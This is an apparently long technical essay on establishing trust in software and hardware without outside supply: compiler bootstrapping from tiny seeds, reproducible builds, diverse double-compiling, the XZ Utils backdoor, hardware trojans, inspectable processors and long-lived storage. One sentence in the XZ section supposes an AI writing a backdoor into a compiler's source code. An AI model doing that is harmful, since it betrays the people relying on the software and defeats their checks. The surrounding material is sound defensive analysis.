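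The six hours cover only the seed. Somebody also has to read the source code of every later stage, or an attacker could hide a backdoor there. The Scheme interpreter in Mes has about 5,000 lines of simple C, which one careful person could read. GCC has millions of lines, and bootstrapping does not make it auditable, but it does mean that the source code accurately describes the program. A community that could accept the slower programs TinyCC produces might stop at that stage and have far less code to read.

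The chain also needs old software. Since version 4.8 in 2013, building GCC has required a C++ compiler, which GCC itself provides. Building the GNU C library, which almost every Linux program uses, has required Python since 2018. To get around GCC's requirement, people build an older version first and work forward. A commenter on Hacker News lists the route as TinyCC, then GCC 4.0.4, 4.7.4, 10.4.0 and 13.1.0. An archive for a full rebuild would therefore need the old versions as well as the newest, with instructions for building them and the patches that make them work, including 31 for TinyCC in Guix's chain.

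Other types of processor make this harder still. RISC-V, an open design, appeared long after the old compilers, and the version of GCC that Guix used as an early step does not support it. GCC added support only in a version that needs C++, so the developers had to copy that support back into GCC 4.6.5, which does not need C++. In 2023 the Guix bootstrap worked only on x86 computers, though the developers expected it to work soon on RISC-V and on ARM, the type of processor in most phones.

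### What the small seed leaves out

LWN's *The Guix (almost) full-source bootstrap* (2023) has "almost" in its title because Guix runs the first build steps with a ready-made copy of Guile, another program that runs Scheme. This copy is about 25 MiB, a tenth of the original seed, and reading it at a byte a minute would take another 50 years. In 2023 the developers were trying to extend Mes so that it could do more of Guile's work.

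The build also runs on an existing operating system kernel. Even if the 357-byte seed is clean, a corrupt kernel could give the compiler a different file from the one on the disk, or change the compiler's output while saving it. Corrupt firmware could tamper with the kernel, and a corrupt processor could tamper with everything that runs on it. The kernel, firmware, processor and driver make up the trusted base, the parts whose corruption would defeat every check that runs on top of them.

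The live-bootstrap project tries to remove the driver and the kernel from that list. Its aim is an automatic path from a minimal seed to a complete operating system. According to the project's list of steps on git.stikonas.eu, the computer starts with no operating system at all:

1. A tiny program called builder-hex0 starts the machine and builds a slightly larger kernel from hexadecimal source code.
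2. That kernel, which includes its own simple command interpreter, runs the stages from hex0 to Mes and TinyCC.
3. TinyCC compiles Fiwix, a small kernel similar to Unix.
4. Further stages run on Fiwix until they can build Linux, which then takes over.

A commenter on Hacker News counted 181 steps to Linux. The stage0-posix README describes the kernel problem as solved "up to the firmware level" and invites hardware developers to continue down to the transistors.

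This path is inconvenient. In Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026), a record of the developers' online chat, one developer explains that the display is the only hardware the build can reach before Linux starts. Everything else happens in memory, so a power cut before then would presumably lose all the work, which matters to a group with a solar panel and an unreliable battery. The builder-hex0 kernel also cannot properly run several programs at once, and another developer warned in the March logs that some build steps may have trouble running under it on a real machine.

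People also cannot start with only a sheet of paper. A 2024 version of the live-bootstrap README says that people must prepare the bootstrap with tools on an existing computer, and calls this a "currently unsolved problem". If that computer is compromised, it could alter the files while preparing them. The owner could reduce this risk by preparing the same disk on several unrelated machines and comparing the results, but those machines would have to be working.

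By June 2026 developers had made part of the process much faster. In Guix's logs, one tester reported that shpack, a project that builds GCC 4.7 from a few hundred bytes of seeds, took just under two minutes. A build that fast is practical for many people to repeat and check for discrepancies. In another discussion that month, one developer objected to calling a process a Linux bootstrap if it relied on an existing kernel, and another replied that bootstrapping had traditionally meant compilers only. Support for processors other than x86 remained incomplete, according to a participant in the June logs, so a person with an old PC could get much closer to a full rebuild than a person with only a phone.

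### Comparing independent builds

Most people will never read even a 357-byte seed, so they have to rely on other people's checks. A reproducible build gives the same output, bit for bit, whoever runs it. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, explain that this lets people compare the results of several independent builders. If a software company publishes a program and five strangers build an identical file from its source code, either the company's file is a faithful translation of that code or all six builders share the same problem.

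Ordinary builds often fail this test for innocent reasons. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) lists three common ones: the date and time that tools write into the file, the name of the build folder, and the computer's language settings. The Bitcoin and Tor projects made early progress by giving every builder an identical virtual machine, a simulated computer with fixed contents. Other developers change the source code and build tools so that these details don't affect the output.

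The compiler for the programming language Go could originally be built with a C compiler, and each later version is built with an earlier one, so anyone can repeat the sequence from the beginning. Cox reports that the Go developers used this sequence to verify the copy of Go in Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, without running Ubuntu.

Reproducible builds are good at exposing an attacker who has broken into one company's build server, but not one who has tampered with the tools that everyone uses. If the six builders all use the same corrupt compiler, they will all produce the same corrupt file. For the same reason, NixOS developers and users who started from Malka and colleagues' altered seed would get matching builds.

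### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, deals with the shared compiler. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked out the details, proved formally that it works under stated assumptions, and tested it. The method needs the suspect compiler's machine code and source code, the source code of its parent, and a second compiler from a different origin. The parent is the compiler that supposedly produced the suspect one, often an earlier version of it.

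The test has three steps:

1. Compile the parent's source code with the second compiler. This produces a new copy of the parent.
2. Use that copy to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

Let c(s, X) be the result of compiling source code s with compiler X. The final result is then c(s_A, c(s_P, T)), where s_A is the suspect compiler's source code, s_P is its parent's, and T is the second compiler.

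In step 1, the new copy of the parent will have different machine code from the original, because T translates in its own way. But both copies come from the same source code, so they should behave identically. Wheeler illustrates this with a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two good compilers will turn it into different machine code, and both versions will print 4. In his test, the program is a compiler and its output is another compiler, so both copies should output the same one. If the suspect contains a hidden backdoor that its source code lacks, the final result will not contain it, and the comparison will fail.

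Wheeler recommends first repeating the process that supposedly produced the suspect compiler, to see whether it gives the same file. He found that it often doesn't, because organisations have not recorded every setting they used. A corrupt compiler can pass this check, so the main test is still necessary.

For the result to hold, the second compiler must support the version of the language the parent is written in, and the parent must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Most importantly, the second compiler and everything else used in the test, including the operating system and the program that compares the files, must be free of any backdoor that would affect the test.

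This last assumption is easier to satisfy than it sounds. The second compiler can be slow, lack useful features and even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect these compilations. The defender can choose it after the attacker has acted, or write one and keep it secret. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in ways that produce exactly the same file. Switching to the second compiler for everything would lose this advantage, because people would again be relying on a single compiler.

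A match shows that the suspect compiler's source code accurately describes its machine code, but the source code could still be harmful. Wheeler mentions that Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 was found in 2016 to be adding data-collection calls to the programs it compiled, which the test would not typically detect. A mismatch does not necessarily mean tampering, since a bug or a forgotten setting can also cause one.

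Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including GCC and a small compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. The developers of Mes later applied it to their own C compiler. They built it on Guix, Nix and Debian, three families of free software, with a different major version of GCC on each, and got identical files. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it increased confidence only to a limited extent, because all three tests used GCC and shared many other components. The Mes developers later got the same result with TinyCC.

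Suppose each compiler has a 10% chance of carrying a backdoor that would fool the test. The chance that three compilers all carry it is 0.1% if their origins are independent, but could still be 10% if they are versions of one compiler and inherited its flaws.

The same goes for the tools around the compiler. If somebody repeated Wheeler's test with an unrelated second compiler but processed every result with the altered strip from the NixOS experiment, both files would contain the same backdoor and could match. A small seed helps because the early Guix chain builds strip from source code and has no ready-made copy for an attacker to alter.

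Huberdeau's *A fully reproducible C toolchain rooted on POSIX shell* (2026) applies Wheeler's idea to the seed itself. His C compiler, pnut, can run as a script in any standard Unix shell, the program that carries out typed commands. From there it can build itself and then TinyCC. A shell is much too large for most people to audit, but programmers have written many shells independently, so people can run the same bootstrap from several of them and compare the results. In the January logs, one developer objected that the process is circular because a shell is itself a compiled program. Huberdeau answered that an attacker would have to corrupt every shell in the comparison.

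A small group rebuilding after a catastrophe could start from hex0 or pnut. One person can check hex0 with a manual and a pencil, but each type of processor needs its own version. Pnut's starting script is the same for every type and runs on almost any surviving Linux machine, but its path to TinyCC so far produces programs only for x86. The group would need to run the script in several different shells, preferably on machines with different histories. It could also use both methods and check that they produce the same TinyCC.

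### When the source itself is dishonest

All these methods compare machine code with source code, so they offer little protection against an attacker who can change the source code. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that logins to his test machines were unusually slow. He traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, compression software that nearly every version of Linux includes. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. The backdoor would have let its owner run commands on other people's servers.

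The attacker split the malicious code into two parts. Most of it was in the project's public repository, disguised as damaged test files. The script that extracted and activated it was only in the tarballs, the packaged source code that the project published with each release. Linux distributions commonly build from tarballs, while people reading the source code usually look in the repository.

*Causes and Canonicalization of Unreproducible Builds in Java* (2025) argues that reproducible builds can prevent attacks of this kind. They can do so only if somebody builds from the repository and compares the result with the published program. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) points out that a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised tarball. Everyone who built from that tarball would get the same backdoor, so their results would match. The paper suggests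 making tarballs reproducible too, so that people can check them against the repository.

That would have exposed the missing script, but Jia Tan could have put the script in the repository as well. Readers could then have found it more easily, but every automatic comparison would have succeeded. A 357-byte seed or a second compiler would not have helped, because both would have faithfully translated the malicious source code. So would a verified compiler, which comes with a mathematical proof that it translates correctly. Nor would a small seed or a second compiler expose a backdoor that an AI had written into a compiler's own source code.

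The compromised versions came out in February and March 2024. Freund found the backdoor within weeks because he was using a connected, up-to-date system, and he could warn everyone else. A community that had filled its archive in those weeks and then gone offline would have kept the backdoor and never received the warning. Storing releases that are a few years old would reduce that risk, since other people would have had longer to find the flaws, but the archive would lack recent repairs. The community could also choose a simpler compression program and read its source code.

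## Hardware its owner can inspect

Even a community that had read every line of its archive would have to run it on chips that somebody else made. It would have to trust the processor, and a corrupt one could, for example, report that two different files were identical. Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuits a hardware trojan. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) points out that finding one takes highly specialised equipment, and that nobody can simply patch it as they could a software flaw.

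### Why a chip is harder to check than a program

Andrew "bunnie" Huang is a hardware engineer who has edited chip designs and spent a decade dealing with electronics suppliers. His bunnie studios essay *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?* starts with how software users rely on experts. Experts review a program and publish its hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the file. Changing a single character of the file produces a very different hash. Users can calculate the hash of their own copy just before running it and, if it matches, know that they have the program the experts reviewed.

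Huang and a colleague built a laptop called Novena and published its designs. Journalists presented it as a computer that people could trust, but the work convinced Huang that open hardware is "precisely as trustworthy as closed hardware", although it has other advantages. A published design shows what the maker intended, but owners have no practical way to check that a processor with a billion transistors matches its design without destroying the chip.

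The label on a chip is weak evidence of what is inside. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, Huang (2023) describes a survey of memory cards all labelled as the same 2 GB Kingston product. He dissolved the casings in acid and found many different chips. The cause was probably counterfeiting and careless sourcing, but an attacker could exploit the same weakness by buying a device, tampering with it and returning it to the shop in its original box for the next customer.

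A laboratory can examine a chip by stripping off its layers and photographing them with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so the owner learns about a sample and has to guess about the rest. If an attacker has altered 100 chips in a batch of 10,000, a laboratory that examines 100 chips at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of them. If the attacker has altered only one chip, intended for a particular buyer, the chance is 1%. The examination also can't detect tampering with the other chips between the laboratory and the buyer.

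Electrical tests leave the chip intact but can miss a trojan that stays inactive until it receives a signal. bunnie studios' *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (2026) gives the example of a few hidden kilobytes of memory that appear only after a program sends the right sequence of words. If the sequence were two 32-bit words, trying every combination at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The extra memory also wouldn't noticeably change the chip's size or power consumption.

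Huang drew three principles from these difficulties:

1. Complexity is the enemy of verification. Without anything like a hash, owners have to rely on their own eyes, and any tool that helps them needs checking too.
2. Owners should verify whole systems. A clean processor is no help if the keyboard records everything they type.
3. Owners should be able to check the machine themselves and then seal it, so that they don't have to start again whenever it has been out of their sight.

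Huang applied them to Betrusted, a design for a pocket device limited to private messages and calls, login codes and digital money. Its keyboard consists only of switches and wires, which the owner can inspect by holding it up to a light. Its black-and-white screen has transistors on the glass large enough to see with a cheap USB microscope, whereas a typical colour screen has a closed controller chip with millions of transistors. The processor was the hardest part, and for it Huang chose the type of chip that Machdyne also uses.

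### Compiling the processor

An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of small logic cells with no fixed job. Each cell holds a table that gives an output for every combination of inputs. The owner's file, called a bitstream, fills in the tables and connects the cells. Machdyne's *Lakritz Computer* lists an FPGA with about 24,000 cells, made by the American company Lattice, and 32 MB of memory. Turning a processor design into a bitstream takes several steps:

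1. The owner obtains the design in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code.
2. An open-source program called Yosys translates it into a network of logic cells.
3. Another, nextpnr, chooses a place on the chip for each cell and a route for each connection.
4. A smaller tool writes the result in the format that the particular FPGA accepts.

The instructions for Machdyne's *Riegel Computer* use this method, with the IceStorm tools for the last step. M-Labs' *HeavyX* used only open tools to put a 32-bit processor on a Lattice FPGA at 100 MHz. The processor follows the open RISC-V standard, so anyone can design a compatible one without a licence.

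The chip factory can't easily target a trojan because it doesn't know what each cell will do. To interfere with the part of a processor that checks passwords, for example, an attacker would have to know where it was, and the owner can move it by giving the tools a different random number. If an attacker altered 24 of Lakritz's 24,000 cells, and the tools placed logic evenly across the chip, any one sensitive cell would land on an altered one in 0.1% of builds. The other altered cells would be more likely to cause random faults than to give the attacker control. Huang argues that a broadly effective attack would need so much extra circuitry that the chip would be visibly larger in an X-ray. He claims that the method is cheap and makes attacks much harder, but not that it prevents every attack.

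Some parts of an FPGA are fixed in place, including the pins that connect to the keyboard and screen and the built-in circuit that reads the bitstream when the computer starts. That circuit handles the entire processor design, so if it were corrupt, it could in principle recognise a common processor and alter the design while loading it. In *Dauug|36* (2024), Marc Abel, a computer scientist at Wright State University in Ohio, rejects FPGAs for security-critical work on the grounds that owners cannot inspect them, a few companies control the market, and a single chip has access to the whole processor design. He adds that somebody could load a different design without leaving visible evidence.

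Abel is right that the silicon and the loading circuit remain closed. But an attacker in the factory would have to guess which processor the owner will load, perhaps years later, whereas an attacker putting a trojan in an ordinary processor would not.

#### Zeitlos and Precursor

Machdyne's own design for these chips is Zeitlos, which combines an operating system with a system-on-a-chip (a processor and its supporting circuits on a single chip). According to Machdyne's *Zeitlos*, it has a 32-bit RISC-V processor, handles graphics, sound and cryptography in hardware, and runs several programs at once on a 640 × 480 desktop. The complete computers cost from €279.95 to €449.95. *Zeitlos* does not give a clock speed, though the processor for Machdyne's earlier Riegel computer ran at 64 MHz.

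The Lakritz bitstream is stored in a flash memory module that the owner can replace. A small open-source startup program on the same module accepts a new processor design over USB. If the owner damages this program while updating it, restoring it requires a special programming device, so anyone storing the computer should store one too.

Huang's company sells Precursor, a pocket computer that grew out of Betrusted. Sutajio Kosagi's *Precursor* lists it at $590. It has a 100 MHz RISC-V processor on an FPGA from Xilinx, now part of AMD, with 16 MB of memory and 128 MB of storage. The company compares its computing power to that of handheld devices from about 15 years before its 2020 release. It can store passwords, type them into another computer over a cable, and approve logins. Its closed Wi-Fi chip is a risk, so a second FPGA separates that chip from the device's secrets.

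Precursor's main FPGA depended on its manufacturer's closed compiler when Huang chose it, a compromise that Lakritz avoids. He preferred the Xilinx chip because a comparable Lattice one uses two to four times as much power, which would leave the battery "dead by noon" instead of lasting all day. Volunteers were working on an open replacement for the compiler and documenting the bitstream format. They did not understand every bit, but Huang thought they understood enough to notice if a file switched on a previously unknown feature.

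Owners can also seal the machine by storing a secret key in the Xilinx chip, which then accepts only bitstreams encrypted with that key. The best-known attack on this takes about a day of unrestricted access to the device, during which the attacker feeds it 1.6 million specially chosen messages. Gluing the relevant connectors shut makes the attack harder. The seal is useful for a machine left in a store room, but it depends on a part of the chip that owners cannot inspect.

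#### Trusting the design tools

Compiling a processor raises the same problem that Thompson demonstrated with compilers. A corrupt copy of Yosys could recognise a popular processor and add a backdoor to it. Yosys and nextpnr are written in C++, so a bootstrap can only build them near the end, after a modern compiler. They normally run on a PC, and Lakritz probably could not compile its own processor with only 32 MB of memory, so its owner still has to trust the PC.

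Following Wheeler's reasoning, a group could compile the source code of the design tools with two unrelated compilers, run both copies on the same processor design, and compare the bitstreams. A match would be good evidence that neither compiler had inserted malicious code into the tools. Both copies must use the same random number, because a different one would change where the tools place the logic and so change the bitstream. Tiny rounding differences between the compilers could also cause a mismatch. The group could agree on a number for the comparison, and then each owner could pick a private number and build that version on two machines.

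Some projects try to keep the whole design small enough to understand. BoxLambda, an FPGA computer made from open-source components, aims to let one motivated person understand both its hardware and its software. By December 2024 its circuits were complete, but its software was still at an early stage.

### Soldering a processor from simple parts

Abel's alternative, Dauug|36, is a 36-bit computer with no complex chips such as microprocessors or FPGAs. Builders would solder a few hundred simple components to a board about 25 cm square. They could then check every connection with a microscope and a meter, because the parts are millimetres across.

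The main components are static memory chips (SRAM), which Abel uses to look up answers. Two six-bit numbers, for example, have only 4,096 possible combinations. The builder stores the sum for each combination at the address formed by the two numbers, and the chip returns the sum when given that address. A chip with 18 address inputs can look up the result of any calculation on 18 bits in about 5.5 nanoseconds. Several chips together cover all 36 bits.

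Dauug|36 is much faster than most computers built from basic parts. According to the Dauug House's *A computer with provable immunity against hacking*, it reaches 16.7 million instructions a second in simulation. The MOnSter 6502, a hobby processor made of 3,218 separate transistors, cannot run faster than 50 kHz. Abel estimates that Dauug|36 will use 10 watts and cost $1,000 to $2,000.

Abel's argument about trojans resembles Huang's. An attacker who tampers with a memory chip would have to know which table the builder will load into it and where the chip will go on the board. Each memory chip in the arithmetic unit also handles only six bits of data at a time. An FPGA's logic cells are small lookup tables too, so Dauug|36 is in some ways an FPGA spread out over a circuit board, where its owner can see the wiring and no single chip handles everything. Abel admits that the chips used as main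 memory are more exposed, since they hold large amounts of recognisable data.

#### Is it immune to attack?

The claim of immunity covers several kinds of attack, and the design handles some better than others. Its main memory should resist Rowhammer, in which a program repeatedly reads memory cells to change data in neighbouring cells that it has no access to. That attack relies on the cheaper type of memory that most computers use, and Dauug|36 has none. Its processor also gives programs no way to overwrite a subroutine's return address, a common target for attackers. These benefits come from leaving features out, and they are plausible even without a formal proof.

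Abel writes that no claim of full immunity is valid without proof, and he postpones the proof until after the design is finished. In 2024 he listed a proof that programs cannot interfere with each other among the substantially missing parts, so "provable" describes what he hopes to show. He also makes an exception for software that persuades a person to switch off the protections, which a proof about circuits could not rule out.

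For a safe supply chain, Abel wants at least two manufacturers for every part, but he knew of only one for the fast logic chips he chose. The static memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the computer must reload its lookup tables from storage every time it starts. An attacker who changed the stored tables could change what every instruction does. Abel expects owners to have to rewrite this storage about every ten years to keep it from decaying, although he intends the computer to last 30.

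Nobody appears to have built a Dauug|36, and there is no public evidence of a working one in 2026. In November 2025 the project still described only a simulation. The input and output circuits and the table loader were unfinished, and a timing problem remained. Abel planned to build a prototype once he was satisfied with the design. The source code in the Dauug House's *Dauug|36 download area* dates from 20 March 2024. A finished machine would be incompatible with every earlier computer, so its owners could not simply run the bootstrap from hex0 to GCC on it.

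### Photographing the inside of a finished chip

Huang's more recent work tries to make ordinary chips checkable. Infrared light with a wavelength above about 1,000 nanometres passes through silicon. Ordinary digital camera sensors can detect a little of that light, but manufacturers fit a filter to block it. Huang removed the filter, shone infrared light through the back of a chip and photographed the metal layer closest to the transistors. He calls the method IRIS, for "Infra-Red, in situ", because the chip stays on its circuit board and still works afterwards. It requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed, which is common in phones.

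No other method he considered combines these advantages. Airport-style X-rays pass through silicon and show little of the circuits. X-ray ptychography can reveal individual transistors without damaging the chip, but it needs a light source the size of a building. The owner would also have to send the chip there and trust everyone who carried it back.

Infrared imaging is too coarse to show a chip's smallest features. In Huang's sharpest images each pixel covers about 1.1 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), while a logic gate in a chip of the 28-nanometre generation is roughly 0.8 micrometres tall. bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* reports that the method has a reasonable chance of counting every gate on older, 130-nanometre chips, but at 22 nanometres it can only rule out more than a couple of dozen hidden one-bit storage circuits.

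That is still enough to rule out many attacks. Kilobytes of hidden memory, which electrical tests would miss, take up enough space on the chip that even a basic home microscope would show them. Huang is less sure about detecting a single row added to an existing memory block at the factory. He calls detection definite in older chips and probable at 22 nanometres. An extra row would store at most a few dozen bytes, but that is enough for a copy of a secret key.

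A small group could afford the equipment. An earlier researcher used a laser microscope costing about a million dollars to take similar images. *Open-IRIS*, a thesis project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, produced an open design for less than $1,000 that can distinguish details about 3.5 micrometres apart. Huang's automated machine photographs a whole chip in minutes. He imagines a few people with such machines publishing reference pictures for owners to compare with what they see through cheaper equipment.

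#### What a photograph cannot show

Transistors depend on small amounts of other elements that the manufacturer adds to the silicon. Huang cites a 2013 paper that proposed a trojan made only by changing these added elements. The trojan would be invisible to infrared light, X-ray ptychography and most electron microscopy. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines whether attackers could also build trojans from the standard gates that chip designers use. Infrared photographs show little of the upper layers of wiring, so an attacker could reroute a connection there.

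Huang proposes combining the photograph with an electrical test. Almost every chip contains a scan chain, a path through its internal storage that lets the factory load patterns and read back the results. A trojan can pass this test by giving correct results and then behave differently afterwards, but to do so it needs extra gates, including a working copy of the circuitry it replaced. The photograph limits how many extra gates there can be, so if the test is complicated enough, the circuitry needed to fake it would be large enough to see.

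Huang estimates that on a 28-nanometre chip, a test that carries forward only a few bits of information from normal operation would force a trojan to take up several square micrometres. He hasn't proved this, and he describes the combined method as probabilistic. Manufacturers would also have to cooperate, since they usually keep their test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain before selling the chip.

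The Baochip-1x, which Huang announced in 2026, is one chip designed for this kind of inspection. An owner with a microscope can compare it with a published design. bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x* describes a 350 MHz RISC-V processor with 2 MB of working memory and 4 MB of permanent storage. CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) gives a starting price of $9.50 for a small board carrying the chip, far less than the price of an FPGA computer.

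Most, but not all, of the design is open. Huang added his processor to spare space on a chip that another company, Crossbar, had designed around a closed processor from ARM. The closed processor remains, and the owner has to trust that it stays switched off. The USB connection, the analogue circuits and the bus, which carries data between the parts of the chip, are also closed. Huang compares them to wires, since whatever goes in one end should come out of the other. The comparison is reassuring about accidental faults, but a bus carries nearly everything the processor reads and writes, so it is a good place for a trojan. Huang acknowledges he cannot rule out a backdoor there.

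### Comparing the machines

The speeds below are not directly comparable. A processor of this type can complete at most about one instruction per clock cycle, or 100 million a second at 100 MHz, while Dauug|36 takes four cycles per instruction.

| Machine | Speed | Price | What the owner can check | What the owner must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeitlos on a Machdyne computer | Not published | €279.95–449.95 | Software, processor design, design tools and circuit board | The FPGA's silicon and loading circuit, and the PC that compiles the processor |
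| Precursor | 100 MHz | $590 | Software, processor design, circuit board, keyboard and screen | The FPGA's silicon and loading circuit, the compiling PC and the manufacturer's compiler |
| Dauug\|36 | 16.7 million instructions a second, simulated | $1,000–2,000, estimated | Everything down to single gates and their connections, once somebody builds it | The memory chips, the stored tables, attached devices and an unfinished proof |
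| Baochip-1x with infrared imaging | 350 MHz | From $9.50, plus up to $1,000 for a microscope | Software, processor design and the approximate layout of the actual chip | The closed bus and other parts, the unused ARM processor and the finest details of the silicon |

For a group with little money, the Baochip offers the most speed for its price, and the group could inspect hundreds of boards with one microscope. The chip has too little memory for the compilers and design tools, so it suits small jobs such as storing keys or controlling a pump. An FPGA computer is a better choice for a group that wants to change or repair its processor. Dauug|36 would let its owner inspect the most, but people can't yet rely on it.

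### Factories abroad

All these machines depend on chips from large factories, which for most owners are in another country. TSMC makes the Baochip in Hsinchu, Taiwan. AMD and Lattice design their FPGAs but pay other companies to manufacture them. Dauug|36 doesn't need the most advanced factories, since older ones can make its memory chips, but a builder still couldn't make those chips at home. Manufacturing new chips from a small industrial base is much harder than checking existing ones.

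Ordinary trade problems can interrupt the supply of such hardware. The first batch of Baochip boards left the factory on 26 June 2026 and then faced a slow customs process on the way to the United States. Huang (2026) told customers in *Dabao Boards Are En Route & New BIO Tools!* that he could not promise when the boards would arrive.

Owners can buy spares in advance, preferably from different manufacturers. Because the processor design is open, a group could load the same one onto a Lattice FPGA and an AMD FPGA, run the same program on both, and compare the results. An attacker would have to corrupt both companies' chips in the same way to make a false answer match. The comparison would detect a trojan that changes results, but not one that calculates correctly while storing a copy of a secret key for someone to collect later.

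## Keeping machines, data and know-how usable without new supplies

Spare machines deteriorate even in storage. The parts that supply power or hold programs and files tend to fail first, while the processors often last longest.

### What wears out first

A power supply turns mains electricity into the low, steady voltage that chips need. It smooths the voltage with electrolytic capacitors, small cans containing a liquid that slowly escapes through the seal. Manufacturers rate the life of these capacitors in hours at a high temperature, and engineers commonly assume that it doubles for every 10 °C below that temperature. A capacitor rated for 2,000 hours at 105 °C would then last 2,000 × 2^6 hours at 45 °C, or about 15 years of continuous use. In a badly ventilated case at 65 °C, it would last less than four years.

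Leaving the machine switched off stops most of this wear, but the insulating layer inside an unused capacitor gradually weakens, so the part may fail when it receives full voltage after many years. Technicians often raise the voltage slowly to restore the layer. Replacing a capacitor takes only a soldering iron and a similar part, although any part taken from old equipment will have aged too.

Hard disks have motors and bearings, which are much harder to repair at home. If 2% of disks failed each year, a disk would have a 67% chance of lasting 20 years, and three disks holding the same files would have about a 4% chance of all failing in that time. Both figures are optimistic, because old disks tend to fail faster than new ones and disks bought together may share a defect. Replacing each broken disk promptly would reduce the risk far more than adding a fourth copy, but the owner would need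 a supply of working disks.

Batteries are probably the worst part to stockpile. Lithium-ion cells lose capacity even when unused, and few are still good after 15 years. A computer that runs directly from a solar panel needs no battery during daylight, but it can shut down suddenly when a cloud passes.

### How memory chips forget

Most portable storage uses flash memory. Each flash cell has a tiny conductor surrounded by insulation. To write a bit, the chip forces electrons through the insulation onto the conductor, where they stay when the power goes off. Their charge changes the voltage at which the cell switches on, and the chip reads the bit by testing that voltage.

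The electrons that store data in flash memory gradually leak out, faster when the chip is hot, and every rewrite slightly damages the insulation that holds them in. Microchip's *Memory Features* lists a minimum retention of 20 years and a life of 10,000 rewrites for the flash in one of its microcontrollers (small computers on a single chip). Solid-state drives store three or four bits in each cell, which requires 8 or 16 distinct levels of charge, so a smaller leak can change the data. The industry standard for consumer drives only requires a fully worn drive to keep its data for one year without power at 30 °C.

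An owner can refresh flash memory by copying the files off and writing them back. Doing this every five years for two centuries would use 40 of the 10,000 rewrites Microchip specifies. The difficulty is having a working computer and someone who remembers to do it each time.

Ferroelectric memory, or FRAM, stores bits in the positions of atoms rather than as trapped charge. *Inside a ferroelectric RAM chip* (2024) explains that each cell contains a crystal of lead, zirconium, titanium and oxygen. A voltage pushes the titanium or zirconium atoms to one of two positions, and they stay there when the voltage goes away. To read a cell, the chip pushes the atoms towards the position that stands for 1. More current flows if they were at 0 and have to move than if they were already at 1. Reading therefore erases the bit, and the chip has to write it back each time.

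Reading wears FRAM slightly for the same reason, but in an archive this hardly matters, and retention matters more. The Japanese manufacturer RAMXEED rates one of its chips for 10^13 reads and writes per byte, enough for one operation per second for more than 300,000 years. DigiKey's *FRAM ICs Extend Endurance in Low-Power Applications*, an article from a distributor of such chips, claims that FRAM data "persists indefinitely" without power, but RAMXEED gives retention limits that depend heavily on temperature.

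The table compares the retention times given for a 1 MB chip in two RAMXEED sources, the datasheet *MB85RQ8MX* (2024) and the web page *Quad SPI-Compatible FeRAM Family*.

| Temperature | Datasheet | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| 125 °C | – | 4.2 years |
| 105 °C | 10 years | 13.7 years |
| 85 °C | – | 50.4 years |
| 55 °C | 95 years | (480 years) |
| 35 °C | At least 200 years | (2,700 years) |

The figures in brackets are extrapolations that RAMXEED does not publish. They use the usual formula for ageing caused by heat, t = A × e^(B/T), where t is the retention time, T is the temperature in kelvins, and A and B are constants for the chip. With the web page's figures for 85 °C and 105 °C, B is about 8,800, and the formula gives 4.2 years at 125 °C. This matches the web page, so RAMXEED probably used the same formula. With the datasheet's figures for 55 °C and 105 °C, B is only about 5,600,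 which gives roughly 290 years at 35 °C. Estimates for the same chip at 35 °C therefore differ about ninefold between the web page and the datasheet.

RAMXEED says it calculated the datasheet's values from qualification tests. Nobody could have observed 200 years of retention directly, because Ramtron, the company that brought FRAM to market, made its first small chip in 1988. Retention at a given temperature also differs between products. Dataweek reports that the Excelon LP line keeps data for 10 years at 85 °C and 151 years at 65 °C. The general advice to keep the chips cool is much more certain than any particular number of years.

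### Machdyne's 200 years

FERRIT, Machdyne's new storage system, uses FRAM memory chips. Based on RAMXEED's datasheet, the claimed 200 years is plausible for the chips in a cool room, but the datasheet doesn't cover the rest of the device.

A storage device also needs a controller, a small processor that passes data between the memory and the computer. Blaustahl, an earlier Machdyne product, is a USB stick that holds 8,000 characters of text (Halfacree, *Machdyne's Raspberry Pi RP2040-Powered Blaustahl Wants to Store Your Text*). Its controller normally runs a program from a separate flash chip. If that flash faded after 30 years, a computer might no longer recognise the stick, although the text would still be intact. Someone with the datasheet and a soldering iron could remove the FRAM chip that holds the text and read it directly, but someone with only the stick might conclude that it was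 empty.

In its plans for Zwölf, a family of small controller boards, Machdyne estimates the life of the device separately from the life of the data. The cheapest type should keep its data for 100 to 200 years but may work for only "5+ years". A type with an FPGA may work for 20 to 100 years, and one that keeps its own program in FRAM may last 100. Machdyne says these are estimates for ideal conditions, and its published figures are inconsistent. The company's roadmap gives the FRAM type 200 years of data retention, while *Zwölf LS30 Microcontroller*, its page for one such board, gives 100. Machdyne's *Zwölf LS00 Microcontroller* gives a board of the cheapest type a working life of ten years.

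Machdyne advertises FERRIT in sizes from 8 to 256 MB. According to its *FERRIT-8*, however, the rack-mounted version holds 64 MB with current modules and will need future ones to reach 256 MB. Machdyne announced the designs as fully open source, but on the product page it only promises to publish the schematics and firmware. Until it does, owners can't audit the controller.

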